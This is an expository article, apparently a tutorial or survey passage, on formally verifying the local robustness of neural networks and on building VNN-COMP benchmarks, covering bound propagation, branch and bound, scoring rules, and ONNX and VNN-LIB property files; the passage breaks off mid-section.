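# Formal verification of neural-network local robustness: building benchmarks and judging what the tools answer

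## What a robustness verifier computes and what its answers mean

Local-robustness verification tries to prove that a neural network gives the same class to every input close to a given one. Verification is useful because networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs they misclassify even though they differ only slightly, often imperceptibly, from one they classify correctly. Testing can find such inputs but cannot rule them out. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels consists of 2,700 numbers, and if each can rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3^2700 variants, too many to test one by one. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the image and the size of the allowed change, and tries either to prove that the network gives every variant the same class or to find one that it misclassifies.

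Much of the public evidence on how well these programs work comes from the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its website lists an edition for every year from 2020 to 2026, after a founding workshop in 2019. In 2020 the teams ran their tools on their own machines, with 4 to 40 processors, so nobody could compare the results. Since 2021 the organisers have run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with networks and properties in common file formats (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*). In the competition, an instance is one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of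 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### The property, and the search for a violation

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. N(x)_i is the score of class i on input x, and t is the class of the original image. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as locally robust at x if every x′ within a stated distance of x receives the same label as x. That distance is the perturbation radius, usually written ε. Distance is measured in the maximum norm, ‖x − x′‖∞, the largest difference between x and x′ in any single value. Under this norm the allowed region is a box, so each pixel value may move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

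*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) also gives the definition in its negative form, that no change of size at most ε leads the network to a different label. The two forms are equivalent, but tools work on the negative one because they can search for such a change. Brix and colleagues write the condition for robustness as a strict inequality, N(x′)_t > N(x′)_i for every other class i. A counterexample is therefore any x′ in the box on which some other class scores at least as high as t, so a tie counts as a violation. In a network that distinguishes 43 kinds of traffic sign, any of the 42 other classes could match or exceed t's score.

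It helps to fold these comparisons into one number, the margin

m(x′) = N(x′)_t − max over i ≠ t of N(x′)_i.

The network is locally robust at x exactly when the minimum of m over the box is positive, so verifying robustness means bounding that minimum.

The property is local, so a proof for one image gives no information about any other. Katz and colleagues also tried a global version, in which two copies of the network run side by side on any two nearby inputs. This doubles the number of neurons and no longer confines the inputs to a small box, so they could verify it only for small networks. Postovan and Erașcu confine their traffic-sign benchmark to the local property for a similar reason.

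A network that is robust at one radius around an input is robust at every smaller one, so a verifier can also be used to narrow down the largest safe radius. Katz and colleagues did this with a prototype network for the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance system. The network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. They tested five input points at radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At the first point, they found counterexamples at 0.05 and above and proved robustness at 0.025 and below. At the fifth, they proved robustness at every radius tested, but the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1.

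### What a tool can return

The names of the tool's answers seem backwards to newcomers because the tool searches for a violation. *Sat*, short for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. *Unsat* means that no counterexample exists, so the network is robust on that box. The terms come from Boolean satisfiability solving.

A tool can end without an answer in three ways. It returns *unknown* when it has exhausted its methods and stops by itself. A *timeout* means that the time limit passed and the organisers terminated the program. An *error* is a crash, for instance because memory ran out or the network contains a layer that the tool cannot handle. All three score zero in the competition and leave open whether the property holds.

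Anyone can check a *sat* answer by running the network on the input that comes with it and comparing the scores, although rounding complicates this. In the competition, an *unsat* answer comes with no comparable evidence, so accepting that the network is robust means trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of *unsat* as a longer-term goal.

A verifier is sound if it never reports *unsat* when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it settles every instance of the kind it supports. A verifier can have either property without the other, and a complete verifier can still time out on every instance in a benchmark.

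SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen entered in 2026 as a baseline, is sound but incomplete. It runs an attack to look for counterexamples, then computes guaranteed bounds on the margin, and returns *unknown* if neither step gives an answer. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, is unsound. It samples the network at many points, refines the most extreme outputs it has found, and returns *unsat* when those outputs stay clear of a violation. The range of outputs it has seen lies within the true range and may not cover all of it, so the tool can miss a violation. Its author, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

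A proof that a verification algorithm is sound does not guarantee that its implementation is sound. Katz and colleagues proved their inference rules sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their implementation used double-precision numbers and checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps.

### Bounds, relaxation and splitting in one example

Take a network with one input, two classes and a hidden layer of two neurons. The neurons apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones by zero. Let the original input be 0 and the perturbation radius 1, so that x runs over [−1, 1], and let the margin be

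m(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

The margin in this example is simple enough to plot. It stays at 0.3 up to x = 0, rises to 0.8 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.3 at x = 1. Its minimum is 0.3, which is positive, so the network is robust. The margin of a network with thousands of inputs can't be plotted, so a verifier has to assess its minimum indirectly.

The cheapest method is interval bounds. Since x lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron receives x − 0.5, which lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. Taking the worst end of each range gives

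m ≥ 0.3 + 0 − 2 · 0.5 = −0.7.

This is the simplest form of bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain every value a neuron can take. The bound is correct but useless because it combines a value of 0 for the first neuron, which requires x ≤ 0, with a value of 0.5 for the second, which requires x = 1. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

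A linear relaxation keeps some of that connection. Both neurons in the example are unstable, meaning that the range of their input contains the switching point 0, so neither is simply on or off over the whole box. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph the three lines enclose a triangle, with the bent ReLU curve as two of its sides; hence the name triangle relaxation. For the first neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, and the relaxation leaves ReLU(x) ≥ max(0, x) as the lower bound. For the second, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, and the upper line becomes (x + 1)/4. The first neuron enters the margin with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so the worst case uses the lower bound of one and the upper bound of the other:

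m ≥ 0.3 + max(0, x) − 2 · (x + 1)/4 = −0.2 + max(0, x) − x/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, where it equals −0.2. That is better than −0.7 but still below zero, so the instance remains unresolved. The true margin at x = 0 is 0.3. The relaxation reaches −0.2 only because it lets the second neuron output 0.25 when its real output is 0, so the negative bound is not evidence of a robustness violation.

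Fast tools usually simplify further and bound each unstable neuron from below with a single line, such as ReLU(x) ≥ αx for some slope α between 0 and 1. The bound then becomes −0.2 + (α − 0.5)x, whose minimum over the box is −0.2 − |α − 0.5|. This minimum is −0.7 when α is 0 or 1, which is no better than intervals, but setting α to 0.5 recovers the full −0.2. α,β-CROWN, which came first in 2026, is strong partly because it improves such bounds by gradient ascent.

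Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting an undecided problem into cases and bounding each separately. Split the box at x = 0, where the first neuron switches. On the left half, [−1, 0], both neurons receive inputs of at most zero, both output 0, and m = 0.3 throughout. On the right half, [0, 1], the first neuron is always on, so ReLU(x) = x exactly. The second is still unstable, but its input now lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and its upper line tightens to x/2. Hence

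m ≥ 0.3 + x − 2 · x/2 = 0.3.

Both halves have a lower bound of 0.3, which is the true minimum, and the verifier can return *unsat*.

Splitting also works with plain intervals, only more slowly:

| Part of the box | Interval bound | Triangle bound | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−1, 1] | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| [0, 1] | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.3 | not needed | 0.3 |
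| [0.5, 1] | −0.2 | not needed | 0.3 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.3 | not needed | 0.55 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.05 | not needed | 0.3 |

Finishing takes all seven rows with intervals and three with the triangle. Designers of verifiers often have to choose between a bound that takes less computation per case but must be run on many cases, and one that takes more computation per case but is run on fewer.

In the example, splitting the input at 0 also fixes the state of a neuron, but splitting on inputs and splitting on neurons are generally different strategies. Halving the range of one pixel among thousands barely changes the bounds, so on image networks tools tend to split on neurons, with one case for "on" and another for "off". The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Once a case has fixed every neuron, the network is linear there and a linear program gives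 the exact minimum, which makes the method complete. It can be slow, because n unstable neurons allow up to 2^n combinations of states.

### Why an attack can only refute

Most tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, usually with a PGD (projected gradient descent) attack. The attack starts somewhere in the box, computes the gradient of the margin, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, moves back to the nearest point of the box if the step left it, and repeats. If it reaches a point with m ≤ 0, the instance is *sat* and no proof is needed.

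A failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. If the radius in the example increases from 1 to 1.5, the box includes x = 1.5, where the margin is 0.3 + 1.5 − 2 = −0.2, so the network is no longer robust. An attack that starts below 0 stays where it is, because the margin is flat there and the gradient is zero. If it starts between 0 and 0.5, the margin decreases to the left, so the attack moves left until it reaches the flat part and stops. Only a start above 0.5, in the last third of the box, leads to the counterexample. From the rest of the box, the attack ends with a margin of 0.3, the same result as at radius 1, where no counterexample exists.

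More restarts would fix this toy problem, but no number of restarts can prove that a real network is robust. SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, includes instances with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD.

A simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, and more complex methods help mainly with proofs. On the regular track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 *sat* and 544 *unsat* answers for SuperSimple, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

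### NP-completeness and the single instance

Katz and colleagues showed in outline that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which a short certificate suffices to confirm a "yes" quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Their argument turns the classic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, negation becomes 1 − x, and a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes

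1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 as soon as one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The clause values sum to the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true.

The proof needs inputs to behave like true and false, but they may also take values between 0 and 1. To exclude these, it computes ReLU(c − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + c) for a small constant c and requires the result to lie between 0 and c. Both terms are zero at x = 0.5, so 0.5 is not excluded. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) criticised this step and repaired it. The paper also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which had assumed without argument that a counterexample never needs an unmanageably long description. The theorem still holds, and the paper strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

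Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm settles every ReLU instance in time polynomial in its size. This result describes how worst-case time grows as instances grow without limit, and it implies nothing about one particular network, image and radius. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can be solved in polynomial time once the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. If the radius is so small that no neuron switches within the box, the verifier has no neurons to split, however large the network.

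The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2^300 cases, but Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined the rest. Kaulen, preparing a benchmark for 2026, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness tasks from six image networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, and 2,994 timed out. For one architecture, the timeout rate was 14.33% in the version trained for a radius of 2/255 and 1.32% in the version trained for 8/255. The tasks for both versions are instances of the same NP-complete problem, so NP-completeness cannot explain the difference. Explaining why a particular instance timed out requires checking how many of its neurons are unstable and how loose its bounds are.

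Complexity theory explains why *sat* answers are generally easier to check than *unsat* answers. A *sat* answer always has a short certificate, the counterexample. If every *unsat* answer also had a short proof, NP would equal co-NP, which few theorists expect. Particular *unsat* answers may well have short proofs, but this can't be guaranteed in advance.

### The main families of tool

The tools differ mostly in how they compute bounds and organise the splitting.

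- Bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, as in α,β-CROWN, pushes linear bounds through the network for many cases in parallel.
- Reachable-set methods push a whole geometric set through the layers: CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes (the shapes a cube takes under a linear map and a shift), while NNV and nnenum use star sets, which can carry additional linear constraints and so fit more tightly.
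- SMT-style search, as in Reluplex and the newer NeuralSAT, treats the state of each neuron as a logical choice, backtracks when a choice leads to a contradiction, and in NeuralSAT's case learns from the conflict.
- Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and hands the resulting equations to a general-purpose optimiser.

The last approach needs a finite bound on every neuron's input, which the box of a robustness problem always provides. It has performed poorly on its own. Katz and colleagues gave the commercial optimiser Gurobi eight simple queries about the collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Gurobi solved the three that needed no case-splitting and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

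Most current tools combine several methods. α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming on some smaller networks, and Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor.

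## Choosing the networks, images and perturbation sizes

Someone who builds a robustness benchmark chooses a network and its training method, then the images, the perturbation radius, a filter that discards unwanted instances, and the time limit. Each choice depends on the earlier ones. For example, an image that withstands an attack at a radius of 1/255 may not withstand it at 2/255, so changing the radius means filtering again. These choices determine how many instances are *sat*, how many are *unsat* and how many no tool can settle.

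### The network and its training

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. The ViT benchmark uses two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches through self-attention. Each has at most 76,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances.

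The training method affects both how often a network is robust and how easily a tool can prove it. Standard training reduces errors on the training images but doesn't constrain the network's behavior on the inputs around them. As a result, many instances are *sat* at a moderate radius, and even where the network is robust, unstable neurons can leave the bounds too loose for a proof. Adversarial training runs a PGD attack on each training image and trains the network on the resulting image. This makes the network robust on more images, but proofs don't necessarily become easier, because the attack tests single points and the training does nothing to tighten the bounds.

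Certified training puts a guaranteed bound into the training objective. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training uses intervals to compute a lower bound on the margin around each image, and adjusts the weights to raise it. In the one-input example above, this bound was −0.7 although the true minimum was 0.3. Adversarial training would have little to correct there, since no attack succeeds, but IBP training would still adjust the weights to raise the bound. Set-based training, which the CORA team uses, propagates zonotopes instead of intervals.

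Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that adversarial training significantly improved the distribution of the critical radius, the perturbation size at which an image stops being robust, in most cases, on both training and test images. One of the networks behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which used certified training for a radius of 2/255, classifies 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 66.04% of the test images are both correctly classified and provably robust. The same architecture trained for 8/255 reaches 57.19% and 35.49%.

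The CORA benchmark comes closest to a controlled comparison. It uses one architecture, seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons, trained on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). Each dataset has three networks, one with standard training and two with certified training (IBP and set-based). The nine networks share 60 property files and make 180 instances, so each file apparently serves all three networks for its dataset. This is a good design, because any difference between the three answers must then come from the training. The benchmark doesn't cover adversarial training, since none of the networks was trained with PGD.

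The published totals pool all nine networks, so nobody can tell which training method produced the proofs. A proposer who varies the training should report results per network. The two best tools in 2026 each found 127 counterexamples and only 25 proofs, and left 28 instances open, even though six of the nine networks had certified training. With a large enough radius, any network that predicts more than one class has counterexamples, however it was trained, so certified training alone does not guarantee a benchmark with many provable instances.

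### The images

Benchmark builders usually draw images at random from the test set, drop those that the network misclassifies, and record the random seed. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) describe the image benchmarks of the 2022 competition this way in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*.

Misclassified images have to be excluded because the property file specifies which class must keep the highest score. If that is the true class, the unperturbed image is already a counterexample and the instance is trivial. If it is the network's wrong prediction, a proof would only show that the network gives the same wrong answer under every allowed perturbation. The two ViT networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of test images correctly, so this excludes about four in ten. Any robustness rate then applies only to correctly classified images and has to be multiplied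 by the accuracy to give a rate for all images.

Drawing images at random keeps the proposer from picking ones that suit a particular tool, and anyone with the seed can regenerate the set. Changing the seed produces new images, which prevents teams from tuning their tools to individual instances. In 2025, participants had to fix their tool parameters before the organisers released the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Teams can still tune their tools to the networks if the networks stay the same.

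### The radius

Instances are hard when the perturbation radius is close to the image's threshold, below which the network is robust and above which it is not. In the one-input example, the margin beyond x = 0.5 is 1.3 − x, so the threshold is 1.3. At a radius of 0.5, the second neuron is off throughout the box, and plain intervals give the exact minimum margin of 0.3. At 1.29, the network is still robust, but the minimum margin is 0.01, so a verifier cannot prove robustness if its bound is off by more than that. At 2, a PGD attack finds a counterexample from more than a third of all starting points.

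The simplest choice is a single fixed radius. The ViT benchmark uses 1/255, one brightness level, for every image. The difficulty still varies because thresholds differ between images. Using several radii per image, as the traffic-sign benchmark does, gives instances on both sides of the threshold. In ml4acopf, a benchmark on power-grid control, the perturbation size and the tolerated violation were adjusted until a simple PGD attack no longer succeeded. This brings instances close to the threshold, though some may lie beyond it and have counterexamples that the attack missed.

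The threshold can also be computed exactly for small networks. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) write the network as a mixed-integer program. For each wrong class, they find the smallest perturbation at which that class's score reaches the correct class's. The smallest of these is the threshold r\*. Any radius below r\* gives a robust instance, and a radius just below it gives one with almost no slack. Building the benchmark this way requires solving the verification problem exactly, which rules out the networks that are hardest to verify.

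Under the maximum norm, a proposer can also vary how many input values may change. The VGGNet16 instances range from a single perturbed pixel to all 150,528 input values. Some of the boxes therefore have very few dimensions, which makes proofs for a network of that size less surprising.

### Filtering, and the loss of ground truth

Many of the instances produced so far will not distinguish between tools, because a quick attack finds a counterexample or a quickly computed bound proves robustness. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, therefore filters out such instances. For ViT, it discards every image for which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts finds a counterexample, and every image that a CROWN-like bound (linear bound propagation without splitting) easily proves robust. It then keeps 100 of the remaining images per network, chosen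 at random, with a time limit of 100 seconds per image.

CIFAR-100 has two residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, with 100 images each and the same time limit. The team removes the images that plain CROWN can prove robust, which matters a good deal because these networks were trained with CROWN bounds. It keeps the breakable ones, and about 18% of the instances have known adversarial examples. TinyImageNet has one residual network, 200 classes and 200 images, with a similar filter. The filters work as intended, since SuperSimple proved none of these 400 instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 from CIFAR-100 and 139 from TinyImageNet.

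One drawback of this filtering is that the percentage of instances proved no longer measures the share of images on which the networks are provably robust. α,β-CROWN proved 63.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances, but the filters had removed the easily proved ones before the competition began. To calculate the share for all images, a reader needs to know how many images each filter removed.

The more serious problem is that the proposer discards the instances whose correct answer is known, and a failed attack does not settle the answer for the rest. As Troxell and colleagues point out, the competition treats an instance as robust when no tool produces a valid counterexample, which assumes that the tools claiming a proof are sound. After filtering, the ViT benchmark consists almost entirely of instances treated as robust on this basis. The α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound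 tools. In 2026 no tool found a counterexample in it, and the tool ACT received full marks for reporting *unsat* on all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove.

The scoring rules show how much the retained counterexamples are worth. Imagine a program that answers *unsat* to everything without opening the network file. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150. On ViT this program would score 2,000 points, the maximum. On CIFAR-100, where tools found counterexamples to 33 of the 200 instances, it would score

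167 · 10 − 33 · 150 = −3,280.

If p is the share of instances with a demonstrable counterexample, blindly answering "robust" on every instance loses points overall once 150p exceeds 10(1 − p), that is, once p is above 6.25%. For CIFAR-100, p is well above that threshold.

However, a program that ran a PGD attack first and answered *unsat* whenever the attack failed could avoid every penalty on CIFAR-100, because SuperSimple's attack alone found 33 counterexamples, as many as any tool. Easy counterexamples expose tools whose own attack is weak or broken, but detecting a false proof from a tool with a competent attack requires counterexamples that attacks tend to miss, such as those planted in SoundnessBench.

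Troxell and colleagues argue that robust but difficult instances are more informative than non-robust ones, because attacks expose the non-robust ones so quickly. To know the correct answer in advance, they build networks that are robust by construction. In one design, pairs of channels share a convolution filter and differ only in their biases, b and c, with b larger than c. If s is the shared response, ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. The correct class scores a positive constant plus the average of these differences, and every other class scores 0, so the network is robust everywhere.

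A verifier that treats the two neurons separately can't detect this. With s between −1 and 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, their outputs lie in [0, 1.5] and [0, 1], so the interval lower bound on the difference is −1. The builder can make the proof harder by changing the number of pairs, the gap between the biases or the constant, while the correct answer stays *unsat*. The team used this and similar constructions to find several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug in popular verifiers. Nobody would deploy such networks, though, so success on them is weak evidence of success on trained ones.

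### Detecting a benchmark that is too easy

Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that no longer separate modern tools. The table compares SuperSimple with the best tool on five of the 2026 benchmarks, using the counts from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple: proofs / counterexamples | Best tool: proofs / counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| malbeware | 150 | 120 / 29 | 121 / 29 |
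| CORA | 180 | 21 / 126 | 25 / 127 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 / 38 | 139 / 47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 / 33 | 127 / 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 / 35 | 139 / 39 |

On malbeware, a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple settled 99.3% of the instances and came within one instance of the overall winner. That leaves too little room to measure progress, though the benchmark can still be used to find bugs.

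α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, so the benchmark no longer separates the top tools. Solving the instances faster doesn't help a tool's score either, because the competition has awarded no bonus for speed since 2025. ACAS Xu still distinguishes weaker tools, since SuperSimple managed only 49.5% and several others fell in between. The benchmark was once hard, with original verification times ranging from seconds to days and some instances never finishing.

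The gap between a simple baseline and the best tool is a better test of a benchmark than the percentage of instances solved. On CORA, the winner settled only five more instances than the baseline, SuperSimple, so a simple attack and a simple bound could settle most of the instances that any tool could settle within the time limit. Judged by the percentage solved, CORA looks harder than malbeware, because even the best tools left 28 instances open.

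A benchmark can also be too hard for the tools to return any answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which tests general-purpose software verifiers on neural-network code, including single layers and activation functions as well as whole networks. On whole networks the solution rate fell to single digits, so without the smaller problems there would have been little to compare. Within a single family of networks, a proposer can get a similar spread of difficulty by timing a trial run and sampling from each band of runtimes, as Kaulen did for Challenging Certified Training.

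Runtime alone doesn't explain why an instance is hard. Troxell and colleagues propose a "Difficulty Profile", a set of quantities that can be estimated for each instance to distinguish sources of difficulty, such as loose relaxations and complicated local geometry. They ran five verifiers on their instances and found that different instances strained different parts of the verification process. They also criticise Relusplitter, which makes existing instances harder by destabilising neurons, because it varies only this source of difficulty. Even a benchmark of 200 instances lacks diversity if they are all hard for the same reason.

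### Dividing six hours

The competition caps the sum of all time limits in a benchmark at six hours, or 21,600 seconds. The proposer divides this among the instances, so 45 instances can have 480 seconds each and 200 can have 108. CIFAR-100 and ViT round the 108 seconds down to 100. ACAS Xu gives its 186 instances 116 seconds each, and safeNLP, a text-classification benchmark, gives its 1,080 instances 20 seconds each. If every instance runs to its limit, thirteen tools could take 78 machine-hours on one six-hour benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list two benchmarks that exceed the cap, linearizenn at 15 hours and ml4acopf at 11.5.

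A longer time limit helps only if tools can settle more instances in the extra time, and a trial run can test this. The CORA team deliberately chose a short limit of 30 seconds per instance, an hour and a half in total, to encourage fast verification.

More instances make the results more precise. If a tool can prove robustness for 60% of the images in a large population, the standard error of the estimated share is about 7.3 percentage points with a random sample of 45 images and about 3.5 with a sample of 200. This assumes that every instance uses a different image.

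### What three images can show

The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 instances, covering three networks, three images per network and five radii per image. The 15 instances for one network are far from independent, because the five answers for an image only locate its threshold, the radius above which the network is no longer robust on that image. The benchmark therefore in effect samples three thresholds per network.

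Suppose a tool proves robustness for all three images at some radius. If only 37% of all images were robust at that radius, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). From three successes out of three, we can therefore conclude only that the share is above roughly 37%, at the 95% confidence level. Twenty out of twenty would raise the figure to 86%, and a hundred out of a hundred to 97%. Three images also cover at most three of the 43 classes of sign.

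A few instances are enough to check whether a tool can load a network, and a single valid counterexample refutes robustness at that image and radius. But three images per network are too few to establish a robustness rate or rank networks of similar quality.

Testing few networks also limits the conclusions, because a ranking of tools based on one or two networks may not carry over to a third. König and colleagues assembled 79 image classifiers, 38 for CIFAR and 41 for MNIST, and used about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years to verify them. No tool was best on all instances. They found the same pattern in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and PeregriNN did comparably well on fully connected networks but each solved many instances that the other missed.

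### Benchmarks written by the competitors

König and colleagues complain that researchers often test a new verification method on benchmarks created solely for that method. A competition reduces this problem, because every tool is also tested on everyone else's benchmarks, but doesn't remove it. Of the 24 benchmarks on the regular track in 2026, 13 came from people who also entered a tool, and seven of those came from the α,β-CROWN team alone or with collaborators. Entrants also select the benchmarks for this track, which includes any that at least half of them vote for.

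The 2026 scores show no obvious advantage for tools on benchmarks proposed by their own teams. On the seven benchmarks from the α,β-CROWN team, α,β-CROWN scored a total of 643.9 out of a possible 700 and Vibecheck scored 646.1, according to the scores in Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN's overall lead of 65.4 points came from benchmarks that other people proposed. The CORA tool came eighth on the CORA benchmark.

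Subtler advantages are harder to rule out. A team is likely to propose networks whose layers its own tool supports and to set time limits that suit its tool's speed. It also knows the benchmark before anyone else, although every team can adapt its tool once the proposals are public. Partly for this reason, König and colleagues compared the tools as a practitioner would, using them as supplied.

Filtering images with one team's method can bias a benchmark, but it is unclear whether the bias helps or hurts that team's tool. Removing the images that plain CROWN can prove takes easy points away from α,β-CROWN, but also from every other tool that would have proved them. The remaining images are hard for CROWN, but might be easy or even harder for another approach. A proposer could measure the bias by including a small random sample of unfiltered instances, though this would use part of the six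 hours on problems that most tools solve immediately.

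## Writing a test problem so that every tool reads it the same way

Each instance in the competition consists of two files and a time limit. One file holds the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that the common machine-learning frameworks can export to. The other holds the property in VNN-LIB, a small language for constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A mistake in either file often produces no error message, and the tools return results for a different problem from the one the proposer intended.

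### The network file

Postovan and Erașcu trained their traffic-sign networks with Larq, a library for binarised networks, and then encoded them in ONNX. A verifier works only on the exported copy, so its proof applies to the original network only if both compute the same function. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified.

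The proposer should export the network in inference mode, because layers such as dropout and batch normalisation behave differently during training. In training, dropout switches off neurons at random, and batch normalisation rescales values using the average of the current batch, so the scores for one image depend on the other images in the batch. In inference mode, dropout does nothing and batch normalisation uses fixed averages from training.

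The exported graph should end at the class scores. A classifier usually finishes with a function that returns the index of the highest score, but the property compares the scores themselves, so this function has to stay outside the file. It's also better to leave out a final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, because it doesn't change the order of the classes and adds a nonlinear layer that every tool must bound.

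Preprocessing can go in either the network file or the property file. Suppose a network expects each pixel value p, from 0 to 255, in the form (p/255 − 0.5)/0.25. The proposer can put this formula at the start of the graph and state the bounds in brightness levels, or leave it out of the graph and apply it to the bounds. In the second case, for a pixel of value 24 and ε = 10, the bounds 14 and 34 become about −1.780 and −1.467, and the radius becomes 0.157. If the formula divides each of the three colour channels by a different number, the same ε gives a different radius for each channel.

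Folding preprocessing into the bounds works when each input value depends on a single pixel value. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so a box around the original photograph doesn't become a box around the resized one. The traffic-sign files avoid this problem by bounding the pixels at the network's own input size. A proof for those bounds also covers changes of up to ε in the original pixels if each resized pixel is a weighted average of them with no negative weights, because such an average can't change by more than ε when none of its terms does. But a counterexample may not be the resized version of any photograph within ε of the original.

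The order of the input values can also cause errors. VNN-LIB 1.0 numbers them in a single list, X_0, X_1 and so on, while the network takes a block with height, width and colour channels. X_1 is the green value of the first pixel if channels come last, but the red value of the second pixel if they come first. A proposer who writes the bounds in the wrong order puts the box around a scrambled image. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* has codes for such layouts, for example BCSS for batch, channels and two spatial dimensions.

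Even a correct export does not fully determine what the network computes. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes the convolution operator in one sentence, with no formula, and refers readers to other libraries for the details of some operators. ONNX also doesn't fix the order of additions, which affects the result because floating-point addition is not associative. Runtimes may choose different convolution algorithms or merge neighbouring layers, so two of them can return slightly different scores for the same file and image.

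### The property file

One of the three traffic-sign networks takes 30-by-30-pixel colour images, so it has 2,700 inputs, and it returns 43 scores. For test image 1678, which belongs to class 38, the VNN-LIB 1.0 property file at ε = 10 has the following form. Lines that start with a semicolon are comments.

```
; one variable per input value
(declare-const X_0 Real)
...
(declare-const X_2699 Real)

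; one variable per class score
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
...
(declare-const Y_42 Real)

; the box: two bounds per input value
...
(assert (<= X_2699 34.00000000))
(assert (>= X_2699 14.00000000))

; some other class scores at least as high as class 38
; (one term for every class except 38 itself)
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_38)
            (>= Y_1 Y_38)
            ...
            (>= Y_42 Y_38)))
```

The operator comes first in each expression, so `(<= X_2699 34.00000000)` means X_2699 ≤ 34. The last input value of the original image is 24, and its bounds are 24 − 10 and 24 + 10. The file contains 2,743 declarations, 5,400 bounds and one disjunction with 42 terms. For the largest of the three networks, which takes 64-by-64-pixel images, the same one-line definition of robustness needs 12,331 declarations and 24,576 bounds. Nobody can proofread a file this long, so proposers generate the files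 with a script, and an error in the script usually affects the whole benchmark.

### Describing the counterexample

The file describes a violation of robustness because VNN-LIB, like the SMT-LIB language it derives from, can only ask whether some assignment of values satisfies all the assertions. Robustness is a statement about every input in the box:

for every x′ in the box, Y_38 > Y_i for all i ≠ 38.

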